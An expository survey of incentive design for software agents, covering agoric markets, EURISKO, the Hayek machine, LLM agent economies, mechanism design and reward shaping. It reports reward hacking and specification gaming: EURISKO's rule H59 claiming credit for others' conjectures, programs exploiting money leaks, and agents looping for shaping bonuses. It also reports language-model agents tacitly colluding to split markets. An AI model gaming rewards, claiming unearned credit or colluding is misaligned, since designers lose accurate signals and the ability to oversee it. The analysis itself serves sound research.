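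5. If the highest bidder's account can't cover its bid, the auction house doesn't run it, and enters a fixed bid for whatever money it has left.

Suppose the price stays at 12, and a program's bid rises by 3 per slice and resets to zero each time the program runs. The bid takes four slices to reach the price, so the program gets about a quarter of the processor's time. If every program starts from zero and rises at the same rate, they take turns, as under many ordinary schedulers. A cap on starting bids ensures that a program on the fastest escalator will eventually run, because after a while no newcomer can start with a higher bid.

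Charging the winner the second-highest bid removes the reason to misreport, because a program's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it does. Suppose a slice is worth 7 to program A and 4 to program B, and each submits one sealed bid. If both bid what the slice is worth to them, A wins, pays 4 and gains 3. A would still pay 4 if it bid 5 or 50, and would lose the slice if it bid below 4. B would gain nothing by bidding any other amount below 7, and if it bid above 7, it would win but pay 7 for something worth 4 to it. If the winner paid its own bid, A would do best by guessing B's bid and offering slightly more, and Miller and Drexler thought such guessing served no useful purpose.

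This reasoning applies only to a single sale. Slices go on sale continually, so A may do better by losing this one at 4 and buying a later one at 1. Miller and Drexler considered such waiting a benefit. A program whose bid rises slowly runs mostly when the price is low, which shifts less urgent work to quiet periods.

### Storage rent

Miller and Drexler proposed charging rent for storage as a way to clear out data that programs will never use again. A conventional garbage collector instead follows references and keeps any item that something still in use refers to.

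A landlord program takes bids for blocks of storage and accepts the highest first, until it reaches a bid for a block too large for the space left. The price in that bid becomes the rent for everyone. If no block may exceed 1 per cent of the storage, and demand exceeds supply, less than 1 per cent stays empty.

In Miller and Drexler's scheme, programs called clients rely on other programs called consultants. A busy consultant pays rent for its storage space from the fees it charges for each use. One that is rarely needed, such as a program holding plans for an asteroid impact, charges its clients a retainer for staying available. If a consultant can't pay, the landlord evicts it and rents the space to a higher bidder.

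This turns the decision about what to keep into a negotiation. A client can cap what it will pay to keep a consultant in storage, and the caps of several clients add up. If the rent is 10 and three clients will pay at most 5, 3 and 1, the landlord evicts the consultant. If the third client raises its cap to 2, the consultant stays.

Rent also handles a case where following references fails. Suppose three files on three companies' computers refer to one another in a loop, and nothing else refers to any of them. Each company's garbage collector keeps the local file because another company's file refers to it. Moving all the files to one machine would reveal the loop, but the companies may not trust one another with their data. Under the rent system, the files earn nothing from outside the loop, so they run out of money and their landlords evict them.

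Miller and Drexler recognised that the negotiation has its own incentive problem. If three clients share a rent of 9, each pays 3, and a client that drops out saves 3 as long as the other two keep paying. Clients could also route their requests through a middleman and pay as one. Miller and Drexler therefore treated retainers as an investment. Anyone who later uses the consultant pays a surcharge, which the consultant distributes to the clients that paid retainers.

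To set the surcharge, the consultant needs to estimate how often its clients will use it. If it averaged their own estimates, heavy users would exaggerate to lower the surcharge, and light users would report zero to raise their dividends. Miller and Drexler designed a payment rule intended to make an accurate estimate a client's best choice when the other clients' estimates are accurate too. A client may still profit from a false report if it has information about how the others' estimates are biased. The consultant could also embezzle the dividends. To prevent this, Miller and Drexler relied on trust between standard components, which would be supplied with the programming environment and would recognise each other by identities that no program could forge.

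All this bookkeeping adds far more overhead than ordinary garbage collection, so they recommended it only for large programs and data stores. A decade later, it was still unclear whether the benefits exceed the overhead. In *Economics-Based Approaches in Multi-Agent Systems and Distributed Information Networking* (1999), Jonathan Shapiro described a scheme in which administrators give each application's owner an allowance of currency to spend on computing resources. He called its overhead on larger systems an open research question.

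### A rule that claimed credit

Miller and Drexler expected agoric systems to improve the software in them. "Through selective rewards", they wrote, markets would encourage useful and efficient programs to evolve. Programs that people paid for could afford storage and would spread, while the rest would disappear. They did not test this prediction with an experiment. It depends on income following usefulness, and an earlier program had already shown how income can fail to do so.

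Douglas Lenat built EURISKO to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb. The program kept a record with labelled slots for each concept and heuristic. The MyCreator slot named the person or heuristic that had created the record, and the Worth slot held a score of up to 1,000. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how EURISKO cut the Worth of a weapon called the energy gun from 500 to 100 as it learned to play a space-battle game. EURISKO rewarded rules for their results, but it was not a market because the rules did not pay each other.

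In his 1983 paper on EURISKO, Lenat recalls that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. At first he couldn't see why. After monitoring H59, he found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a conjecture with high Worth appeared.

This was hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules could modify its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually moved a small part of the program into protected code that the rest couldn't change. Miller and Drexler later built their market on the same kind of barrier.

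In a later summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg compare some of EURISKO's heuristics to viruses. They describe one that named itself as the creator of other useful heuristics and so got used more often. Lenat reports that a rule called H59 claimed a share of the credit for conjectures and had a very high score for work that other rules had done, but he doesn't describe it as spreading.

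### The bucket brigade

Protected code prevents forged credit, but a system can still credit the wrong program while following its own rules. This is a particular danger when many programs contribute to a result and the reward arrives only at the end. John Holland addressed it in the 1980s with classifier systems, collections of simple rules that each have a condition and an action. His bucket brigade method divides the credit by having each rule pass some to the rule before it, like people passing buckets along a line to a fire.

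Suppose three programs answer a client's message. Program A looks up the order, B drafts a reply and C sends it. The user pays 10 for a reply. Each program bids for its turn and pays its bid to the program that went before it.

| Program | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, looks up the order | 2 to the system | 5 from B | 3 |
| B, drafts the reply | 5 to A | 8 from C | 3 |
| C, sends the reply | 8 to B | 10 from the user | 2 |

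The user never pays A directly, but A profits because B will pay for the situation A leaves behind. If A looks up the wrong order, and B has learned that drafts based on the wrong order don't sell, B bids less and A loses money.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000) argue in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that classifier systems never succeeded in building long chains of this kind to solve interesting problems. One reason is that many of Holland's rules are active at once and usually share the reward. Suppose a fourth program, D, bids 1 to be active alongside C but does nothing. C and D each receive 5 from the user. C has paid 8, so it loses 3, while D gains 4. Over time C runs out of money and D survives. D earns money by being active when the user pays, much as H59 gained Worth by being on the list when a conjecture succeeded.

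### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum named his alternative Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), he claimed that its prices would come to estimate the future reward from using a given program. He also claimed that these prices would cause the program with the highest estimate to act next, and would keep out a new program unless it had greater expected value than its direct competitors.

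The design that Baum and Durdanovic tested in 2000 follows three conditions, which they credit in part to Miller and Drexler. Everything has an owner, programs trade only voluntarily, and whatever one program pays goes to another. The programs trade the whole task, and only the program that owns it can act on it, collect a reward for it or sell it.

At each step, every program works out its next actions and the value of the resulting situation, then bids that value, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays the current owner, carries out its own planned actions, and receives any reward plus the winning bid in the next auction. An owner can keep ownership by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

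A program with more than ten times a set starting sum creates a mutated copy, gives the copy that sum, and takes a share of the copy's later profits, typically a tenth. Programs pay a small tax on the computation they use. If a program's wealth falls below its starting sum, the system removes it and returns the remaining money to its creator.

Under these conditions D's strategy fails, because D must outbid C and buy the task to be present when the user pays. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if the existing programs make only profitable trades, a new one can earn money only by increasing what the whole system receives from outside. Programs that make unprofitable trades lose money and disappear.

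Their main test was a version of Blocks World, a standard planning problem. The learner sees four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is a model that it must not touch. The other three contain the same colours in the same numbers, in random order. The learner has to copy the model onto one of these three stacks, one block at a time, then declare that it has finished. If the copy is right, it receives a reward equal to the model's height; otherwise it receives nothing. With a tall model, hundreds of programs may have to act in turn before the reward arrives.

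| Learner | Height of the models it could copy |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 4 blocks |
| Neural network with a function that counts correct blocks | 8 |
| Genetic programming and several other methods | 4 or 5 |
| Hayek machine | 20 to about 50, depending on the instruction set |
| Hayek machine with the counting function | 200, in almost 90 per cent of trials in its best run |

The neural network and the other methods had an easier version of the task because they didn't have to declare that they had finished. Planning programs had done better than these learners. One had solved a related problem with 100 blocks in 11 minutes, though its goal was specified in advance and every block started on the table.

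With the counting function, the programs in the market came to specialise. A few cleared wrong blocks off the copy, around a thousand tried different ways of adding correct ones, and others signalled that the task was finished. Most bids rose with the number of correct blocks, so the program that added the most tended to win. Training took about a week on a 450-megahertz Pentium II, and the trained system then solved a new 200-block problem in a few seconds.

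Much of this success came from the counting function, which Baum and Durdanovic wrote themselves. It gave the programs a good measure of progress to base their bids on. Without it, the programs had to discover such a measure and could handle only much shorter stacks. A later version, Hayek4, used a different programming language and learned a program that could copy a model of any height. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a reimplementation of Hayek4 in which each program can perform only one action and so must cooperate with the others.

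The results were weaker on Rubik's cube. In one run the system unscrambled 80 per cent of cubes given 20 random quarter-turns and 40 per cent of those given 30. Every variant made progress for a few days and then stopped improving. On Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of a traffic jam, the system solved 15 of the commercial puzzles.

Baum and Durdanovic also tested what happened when they broke their own rules. In one experiment they changed only how the winner of each auction was chosen, using a lottery with chances in proportion to the bids, as some classifier systems do. Owners could then lose the task to a lower bidder, and the system never solved a problem with more than six blocks, even with the counting function. In other runs they let money enter the system in ways unrelated to solving problems, and the programs evolved to exploit every such source. For example, if each sale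 brought the seller 1 more than the buyer paid, two programs could get rich by selling the task back and forth without moving a block. Letting money drain away too fast was as damaging and left a population of essentially random programs.

These experiments are good evidence that the ownership rules matter. They also show that the rules must be applied precisely, since a small leak in the accounts redirected the whole population.

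### Rebuilding it with language models

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. Each agent is the same model with a different pair of prompts, one for deciding whether to enter an auction and one for deciding what to do after winning. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, so over one turn an agent's wealth changes by

reward − own bid + next winner's bid

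Agents also pay rent. The system removes any whose wealth falls below zero and creates variations on the prompts of rich agents.

On a set of mathematics problems, training raised the score of a group of agents built on the Llama 3.1 model, each limited to short answers, from 15.9 per cent correct to 57.0 in the best run. The average was 43.9, below the officially reported score of 51.9 for a single agent without that limit. On questions about company filings, where each agent could use only one of four tools, the group improved from 45 to 60 per cent, while a single agent with all the tools scored 45. When Qi and colleagues raised the rent or changed the size of the rewards on the mathematics problems, the average fell to between 39.0 and 41.8.

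According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, these groups had only 10 to 17 agents, whose prompts largely defined their roles. The agents didn't choose their bids. The system gave each new agent a fixed bid slightly above its highest rival's, so that the agent would win at least once. The experiment therefore tested whether payments can pick out useful agents, not what agents would do if they could bid strategically.

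### Rules for programs that calculate

In the Hayek machine, bidding becomes accurate over many thousands of auctions because inaccurate bidders go broke. Mechanism design is the study of rules under which a participant that works out its own best move will report honestly from the start. The second-price auction is the simplest example. In the 1990s computer scientists began to apply mechanism design to programs dividing up work.

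Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) is about agents that negotiate for different owners. In one example, postmen can exchange letters before they set out. Suppose two postmen each have a letter for a near village, a 6-mile round trip, and a letter for a far village, an 8-mile round trip in the opposite direction. Alone, each would travel 14 miles. They agree to divide the work to maximize the product of their savings, and to toss a coin if there is a tie. One goes to the near village and saves 8 miles, the other goes to the far village and saves 6, and on average each travels 7 miles.

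Now suppose one agent hides its letter for the near village. It appears to have only an 8-mile trip to the far village, so sending it there would save it nothing. The rule now always sends it to the near village instead, a 6-mile trip that appears to save it 2 miles. It delivers the other agent's letter there, along with the one it hid.

A different rule removes the advantage. The agents hold a lottery in which the loser delivers everything, with the odds set to maximise the product of their expected savings. If both are honest, the odds are even and each still travels 7 miles on average. An agent that hides the letter has only a 2 in 7 chance of having to deliver everything, but the rest of the time it must take the hidden letter to the near village itself:

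2/7 × 14 + 5/7 × 6 ≈ 8.3 miles

Hiding the letter now adds more than a mile to the agent's travel. Rosenschein and Zlotkin proved that, with lotteries of this type, agents cannot gain by hiding tasks in a wide class of problems, although they can still gain by inventing false tasks in some of them.

Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen's *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (1999) showed that rules that make honesty the best policy can be inefficient. It considered how to divide jobs among computers with different owners, where only the owner knows how long each job would take. A natural rule gives each job to the computer whose owner reports the shortest time, and pays that owner according to the second-shortest. As in the second-price auction, owners do best by reporting honestly. But suppose three jobs would each take 59 minutes on one computer and 60 on either of two others. The rule gives all three to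 the fastest computer, which takes 177 minutes, whereas giving one job to each computer would take only 60. Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic rule that makes honesty the best policy can guarantee finishing in less than twice the shortest possible time.

### Collusion and careless bidders

The second-price auction depends on bidders not cooperating. Suppose again that program A values a slice at 7 and program B values it at 4. If B agrees to bid zero, A wins and pays nothing. A can then give B 2 for its help, which leaves A with a gain of 5 instead of 3 and B with 2 instead of nothing. The processor's owner loses the 4 it would have received. B can also hurt A by bidding 6. B still loses and pays nothing, but A now pays 6. This is worth doing if B will compete with A again later, when A will have less to spend. Miller and Drexler had listed this tactic, forcing a high price on a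 competitor without paying it, among the things a processor market must prevent.

Language-model agents can arrive at something like collusion without being told to. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) reviews a 2024 study of Cournot competition, an economic model in which rival firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. When several goods were on sale, the agents divided the markets among themselves. An auction house that looks only for explicit agreements would miss this.

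Making honest bidding the best strategy also doesn't help when a bidder fails to work out that strategy. Suppose A treats the second-price auction as an ordinary one and bids 3 in the hope of a bargain. B wins and pays 3, although the slice is worth 7 to A and only 4 to B. Bidders in the Hayek machine that made such mistakes would die out, but a shopping agent may keep making them for as long as its owner uses it.

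Developers are now proposing markets for AI agents. *Agent Exchange* (2025) describes a platform, modelled on online advertising exchanges, that would send a user's request to competing groups of agents and choose among them by auction. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, language models acting as buyers showed a strong bias towards the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good offer. Sellers in such a market would do best to compete on speed, even if its designers intended otherwise.

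### When the designer cannot say what is wanted

The second-price auction gives the slice to the program that values it most, as measured by what it will pay. This is a sensible standard for a good result if all the programs have similar budgets. But if A bids 7 only because its owner is rich, the auction may give a trivial job priority over an urgent one.

In Shapiro's example, the administrators of a shared computer use a market partly because they can't specify the result they want. When the machine is overloaded, some owners would rather keep their most important application at full speed, and others would rather slow everything down a little. The administrators don't know which is better for each owner, so they let the owners decide by spending their allowances. The administrators still have to set the allowances, which takes a judgement about fairness that can't come from the auction.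 *Virtual Agent Economies*, a 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes giving each user's agent the same starting sum, so that auctions reflect how much users want things rather than how wealthy they are.

EURISKO shows what can happen when rules capture their designer's intention badly. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the space-battle game, whose rulebooks were meant to simulate real combat. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat won with 96 mostly small ships, while most entrants brought about 20 large ones. The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes, and in 1982 he won again with a different fleet. He thought little of what EURISKO had found would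 apply to real naval design.

Changing the bidding would not have helped the organisers, because their description of a good fleet was wrong. Other researchers responded to faults of this kind by trying to learn the objective from people's behaviour. Mechanism design still takes the objective as given, even in recent work on AI. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, consider an AI agent whose preferences and abilities are unknown to the designer, and which can hide an ability but can't fake one. They prove that the designer need only consider rules under which the agent does best by reporting its preferences and abilities honestly and then following the recommended action, and they work out which behaviour such rules can produce. Their model treats what the human wants as a known function.

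## Designing rewards for learning programs

In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, and the program learns by trial and error which policy collects the most reward. The obvious choice is to reward the program only for finishing the task, but then it may have nothing to learn from. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, a program that chooses at random will finish about once in a million attempts and receive zero reward for the rest.

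Designers therefore add smaller rewards for partial progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) list early examples, including a robot that learned to press keys on a keyboard in 1992 and a group of robots that learned to forage in 1994.

### The bicycle and the vacuum cleaner

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal, which required it to learn to balance and steer at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point, because it earned rewards for about half of each circle and received no penalty for the rest.

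Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to a row of four positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and there is no discounting. Moving right and then left again loses 2, so the best policy is to go straight to the goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right, a move right followed by a move left earns 2 − 1 = 1. Repeating those two moves forever then earns the agent more than reaching the goal. OpenAI later saw similar behaviour in a racing video game and described it in *Faulty reward functions*.

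Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner also gains reward from a loop, by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for picking up a load of dirt and nothing for dumping it, with a discount factor of 0.9. Cleaning the floor once and stopping returns 1, while alternately cleaning and dumping returns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.26. If the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with a clean floor, cleaning once and stopping returns 10, while the loop still returns about 5.26.

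Randløv and Alstrøm had a sound objective, getting to the goal, but spoiled it with a bonus, whereas the vacuum cleaner's designer had the wrong objective from the start.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the original reward plus

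F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and the reverse.

To see why, add up the bonuses over a whole history that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. Every later potential cancels in the same way, leaving a total of −Φ(s₀). With discounting and bounded potentials, the last remaining term shrinks to zero. Without discounting, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. The agent can't change where it starts, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. This preserves both the order of the policies and the size of the gaps between them. The gaps matter because learning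 programs often stop at a policy that is only nearly the best.

Suppose two states, A and B, have Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, with γ = 0.9. The step from A to B gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The step back gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later, so the total for the loop is zero.

The γ in the formula is easy to leave out, but the result fails without it. If the designer gave a reward of 1 for the step to B and a penalty of 1 for the step back, discounting would still reduce the penalty to 0.9, and the agent would gain 0.1 on every round trip. With the correct formula, the agent gains nothing even by staying at B. Each step spent there gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, and these penalties, continued forever, have a discounted value of −0.9, which cancels the reward for arriving.

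Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential form is necessary in a limited sense. Apart from changes of that form, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and adding a constant to them, any change to the rewards will produce a bad policy in some environment, though not necessarily the designer's own. Suppose, as with the bicycle, that the step from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 and the step back gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, going round forever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. If the agent at A could instead finish the task at once for a reward of 4, it will go round in circles. If the reward for finishing is 100, it will finish, because even one round trip would delay the 100 by two steps and reduce its value by far more than 0.9. An arbitrary bonus may therefore work for a designer who knows the environment well, but a designer who doesn't can rely only on the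 potential form.

### Choosing the potential

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. A good potential is close to the best return the agent could get from each state. If the two were equal, the best return from every state in the modified problem would be zero, and the agent could find the right action by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the problem, so the designer has to guess the potential.

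One example in Klassen's slides is a grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal covers about 0.8 squares per move on average, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. At ten squares from the goal, the potential is −12.5. A second example adds numbered flags that the agent must collect in order before going to the goal. The potential in this example also depends on how many flags the agent has collected, because the agent may be next to the goal with every flag still to collect.

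According to course slides from Brown University (2024), a poor potential may slow learning and lead the agent to explore in the wrong places, though the damage is limited because the best policy remains the same. Even sensible potentials don't always help much. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that learning was only marginally faster with them than with ordinary bonuses, but the results depended much less on how large the designer made the bonus.

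### When the original reward is wrong

The theorem compares the agent's behaviour with and without the bonus, but it doesn't show whether the original reward was worth maximising. Suppose the vacuum cleaner still earns 1 for each load of dirt it picks up, and the designer adds a potential of 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one. If the floor starts dirty, the bonuses add up to zero whatever the machine does, so cleaning once and stopping is still worth 1, and alternately cleaning and dumping the dirt is still worth 5.26.

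For the same reason, a potential-based bonus can't fix the mail agent, which scored 10 for archiving the client's message and 9.09 for drafting a reply. If the designer gives the state "answered" a potential of 5, the agent gains 4.5 when the reply goes out and then loses 0.5 an hour. The total is zero, so the agent keeps archiving. A plain bonus of 5, given once when the reply goes out and never taken back, raises the return of drafting to about 13.6, and the agent starts answering clients. That bonus is outside the safe form, and it works because it changes the best policy.

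A designer should use potentials when she trusts the original reward and wants the agent to learn it faster. If she doesn't trust it, potentials will preserve her mistake, because they leave the best policies unchanged. She would do better to treat the reward she wrote as evidence of what she wants, an idea that researchers later made precise. The theorem also poses a problem for anyone trying to infer a reward from behaviour, since rewards that differ only by a potential-based bonus lead to the same best policies.

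### Paying one program among many

When several agents are learning, the designer must also divide credit among them. Lu and colleagues extended the shaping theorem to games between several agents, showing that a potential-based bonus doesn't change the game's stable outcomes. But those outcomes may be bad if the original rewards put the agents in conflict.

Suppose a search company has three crawlers (programs that fetch web pages), and each can fetch one page an hour. Three pages have changed, and fresh copies are worth 5, 3 and 2 to the company. A second copy of the same page is worth nothing. The group gets its best score, 10, when each crawler fetches a different page.

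If the company pays each crawler the value of the page it fetches, all three fetch the page worth 5. Each earns 5 even though the others fetch the same page, and none could earn more elsewhere, so the company gets 5 instead of 10. Splitting a page's value among the crawlers that fetch it seems fairer and works better, but the company still gets only 8. Two crawlers fetch the page worth 5 and earn 2.5 each, and the third fetches the page worth 3. Neither of the first two switches to the page worth 2, because it would earn less there.

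David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, proposed paying each agent the difference it makes:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

Here G is the group score and Dᵢ is agent i's reward. They called this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. Later researchers usually call it a difference reward.

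If all three crawlers fetch the page worth 5, the group score is 5. It would still be 5 without any one of them, so each earns 0. A crawler that moves to the page worth 3 raises the group score to 8 and earns 3. One of the remaining two can then earn 2 by moving to the last page. Each crawler then earns the full value of its own page, and moving to another crawler's page would reduce its reward to 0.

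| Each crawler earns | Where the crawlers settle | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the page it fetches | All three on the page worth 5 | 5 |
| An equal share of that value | Two on the page worth 5, one on the page worth 3 | 8 |
| The difference it makes | One on each page | 10 |

The method works because the second term, the score without agent i, doesn't depend on what agent i does. If the agent raises its reward by 3 by changing its action, the group score also rises by 3.

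Wolpert and Tumer argue in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* that an agent in a large group can't learn from the whole group score, even though rewarding every crawler with that score would align their interests just as well. With a thousand crawlers, the others' choices may raise or lower the group score by hundreds in an hour, so a crawler that has just improved its own choice by 3 can't detect the effect. Subtracting the score the group would get without that crawler removes most of the noise.

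Difference rewards are closely related to the second-price auction. In the earlier sale of a processor slice, program A gained 3. Its difference reward would also be 3, because the slice produces 7 with A present and 4, its value to program B, without A. In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert acknowledge the resemblance, and point out that they don't need to elicit honest reports because they write the agents' objectives themselves. The rewards also don't have to add up to the money available, because they are only training signals. In the chain of programs that answered a client's message, removing any one of A, B or C would have lost the whole payment of 10, so each would earn a difference reward of 10. No market could pay that total of 30 out of 10. Program D, which got rich from its position next to C without doing anything,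 would earn 0.

### Collecting tokens on a grid

Tumer and colleagues tested the idea on a grid scattered with tokens, each worth between 0 and 1. An agent collected a token by moving onto its square, and the token was then gone until the next round. In the smaller experiment, 10 agents learned over 1,000 rounds on a 10-by-10 grid, with 10 moves each per round.

Agents rewarded only for the tokens they collected themselves did worse than agents moving at random, because they all learned to chase the most valuable tokens. Agents rewarded with the group score improved, but slowly. Agents given difference rewards came close to the best possible result. With 100 agents making 32 moves each on a 32-by-32 grid, those rewarded with the group score found it even harder to improve, because each agent had a smaller effect on the total.

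A small example from the same paper shows how the reward handles actions that lower the group's score later. Two agents have two moves each, and there are two tokens, worth 10 and 5. Agent 2 can reach the 10 in one move, but agent 1 would reach it a move later. Only agent 2 can reach the 5. If agent 2 takes the 10, it gets a reward of 10 for that move. On the next move, agent 1 finds the token gone, so the group scores 10 less than it would have without agent 2, and agent 2 gets a reward of −10, which brings its total to 0. Going for the 5 would give agent 2 a total reward of 5 and raise the group's total from 10 to 15. Under the selfish reward, agent 2 takes the 10, and would go back to taking it even if the pair found the better arrangement by chance.

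In these experiments the designer could easily calculate what the group would have scored without a given agent. Outside a simulation this takes a model of the world, and a wrong model gives wrong rewards. The designer must also decide what "without the agent" means. Wolpert and Tumer got better results by comparing an agent's action with its average action, instead of with its absence, in a game where players choose which night to visit a bar that is unpleasant both when crowded and when empty. Vidal, summarising their work for students, thought it was still unclear how well the method would work on more complex problems. A difference reward, like a shaping bonus, also does not correct a flawed group score. If the company counts spam pages as fresh content, its crawlers will efficiently split up the work of collecting spam.

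### A different objective for a limited agent

So far, the designer has wanted the agent to maximise the designer's own objective. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward function would lead an animal or a program to score best on a separate measure of success. They took an evolutionary view, in which natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but an animal's own rewards come from things like food.

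Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the question to engineering. The designer has an objective reward, which measures what she wants, and chooses an internal reward, which the agent tries to accumulate. The best internal reward is whichever one produces the behaviour that scores highest on the objective reward:

R* = the R that maximises E[objective return of an agent that pursues R]

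Researchers call this the optimal reward problem. An agent with unlimited memory and computing power should receive the objective reward, because it will find the policy that maximizes that reward. Sorg and colleagues argued that a limited agent often does better with a different reward, and that the right choice depends on the agent's limits.

In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in three parallel corridors. One worm at a time sits at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so the objective reward is 1 per worm. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has searched. It plans as though its current observation contained everything relevant about the world.

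The alternative reward combined a term for eating, weighted 0.147, with a term for doing something the bird had not done recently in the same place, weighted 0.989. Sorg and colleagues found these weights by trying many combinations in simulation and counting the worms eaten. They then ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials.

| Agent | Worms per step | Roughly one worm every |
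|---|---|---|
| Limited agent, rewarded for worms only | 0.0000086 | 116,000 steps |
| Agent that moves at random | 0.0060 | 167 steps |
| Limited agent, with the tuned reward | 0.0745 | 13 steps |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 steps |

When the bird was rewarded only for what the designer wanted, it ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than if it had wandered at random. The tuned reward made it keep moving to places it hadn't visited for a while, which largely made up for its missing memory.

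In another experiment the agent could see the worm, but its route passed through a dark room where it couldn't tell two squares apart. With the objective reward, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other, and it ate only 0.0138 worms per step. With a reward that penalised places where its predictions had been poor, the agent took the long way round and ate about 0.0896 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room. The same reward with its weights rounded off also worked well in a different environment, where a fan blew the agent backwards, which is some evidence that a designer need not design a reward from scratch for every task.

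Unlike a potential-based bonus, these rewards change the policy the agent is aiming for. They are fitted to one agent's weaknesses, so they stop helping once those weaknesses are gone. Sorg and colleagues tested this in a version where the bird could see the worm, varying how many steps ahead it could plan. The tuned reward helped most at intermediate depths. At eight steps or more, the bird could always plan far enough ahead to reach the worm, and no internal reward could improve on the objective one. A designer who replaces an agent with a more capable one therefore can't assume that the old reward is still a good choice. For example, a bird with a good memory and a strong reward for novelty might well pass up worms to visit new squares.

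Searching for a good internal reward also takes computing time that the agent could have spent on planning. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues had the agent spend part of a fixed computing budget on improving its reward and the rest on improving its policy. They found that this could work better than spending the whole budget on the objective reward.

All of this requires an objective reward that the designer can measure. Worms are easy to count, but the quality of a mail agent's work is harder to measure. If the designer could score the agent only by whether the inbox was empty, the same search would find the internal reward that makes a limited agent best at emptying the inbox, whether or not it handled the mail well.

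### Changing the rewards of somebody else's agent

A designer who didn't build an agent may not know what reward it already has. Haoqi Zhang and David Parkes, whose later grant proposal appears above, studied this problem in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008). In their setting, the designer can't give the agent orders but can attach limited extra rewards to some of the states it visits. The designer tries to choose rewards that lead the agent to the policy the designer values most.

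Suppose another company's crawler fetches page 1 every hour, and the owner of page 2 wants it to fetch page 2 instead. She doesn't know how much more page 1 is worth to the crawler. She offers a reward of 2 for fetching page 2, and the crawler keeps fetching page 1, so the difference in value is at least 2. She then offers 4 and it switches, so the difference is at most 4. An offer of 3 would narrow the range further.

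Zhang and Parkes generalised this to Markov decision processes, where a payment in one state also makes the states leading to it more attractive. After each offer, the interested party observes the agent's new policy. That policy must be at least as good for the agent as any other, given its unknown reward plus the payments, which rules out some of the rewards the agent might have. She then makes a new offer based on the rewards that remain. She can stop as soon as she has payments that work, even if she doesn't know the agent's reward exactly. Zhang and Parkes proved that finding the best payments is computationally hard in general, but in their experiments the procedure usually found them after a few offers.

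The procedure treats each response as sincere. A crawler whose owner expected the offers to rise could turn down 4 and wait for 6, and the owner of page 2 would then overestimate page 1's value to the crawler.

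## Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a reward function from behaviour

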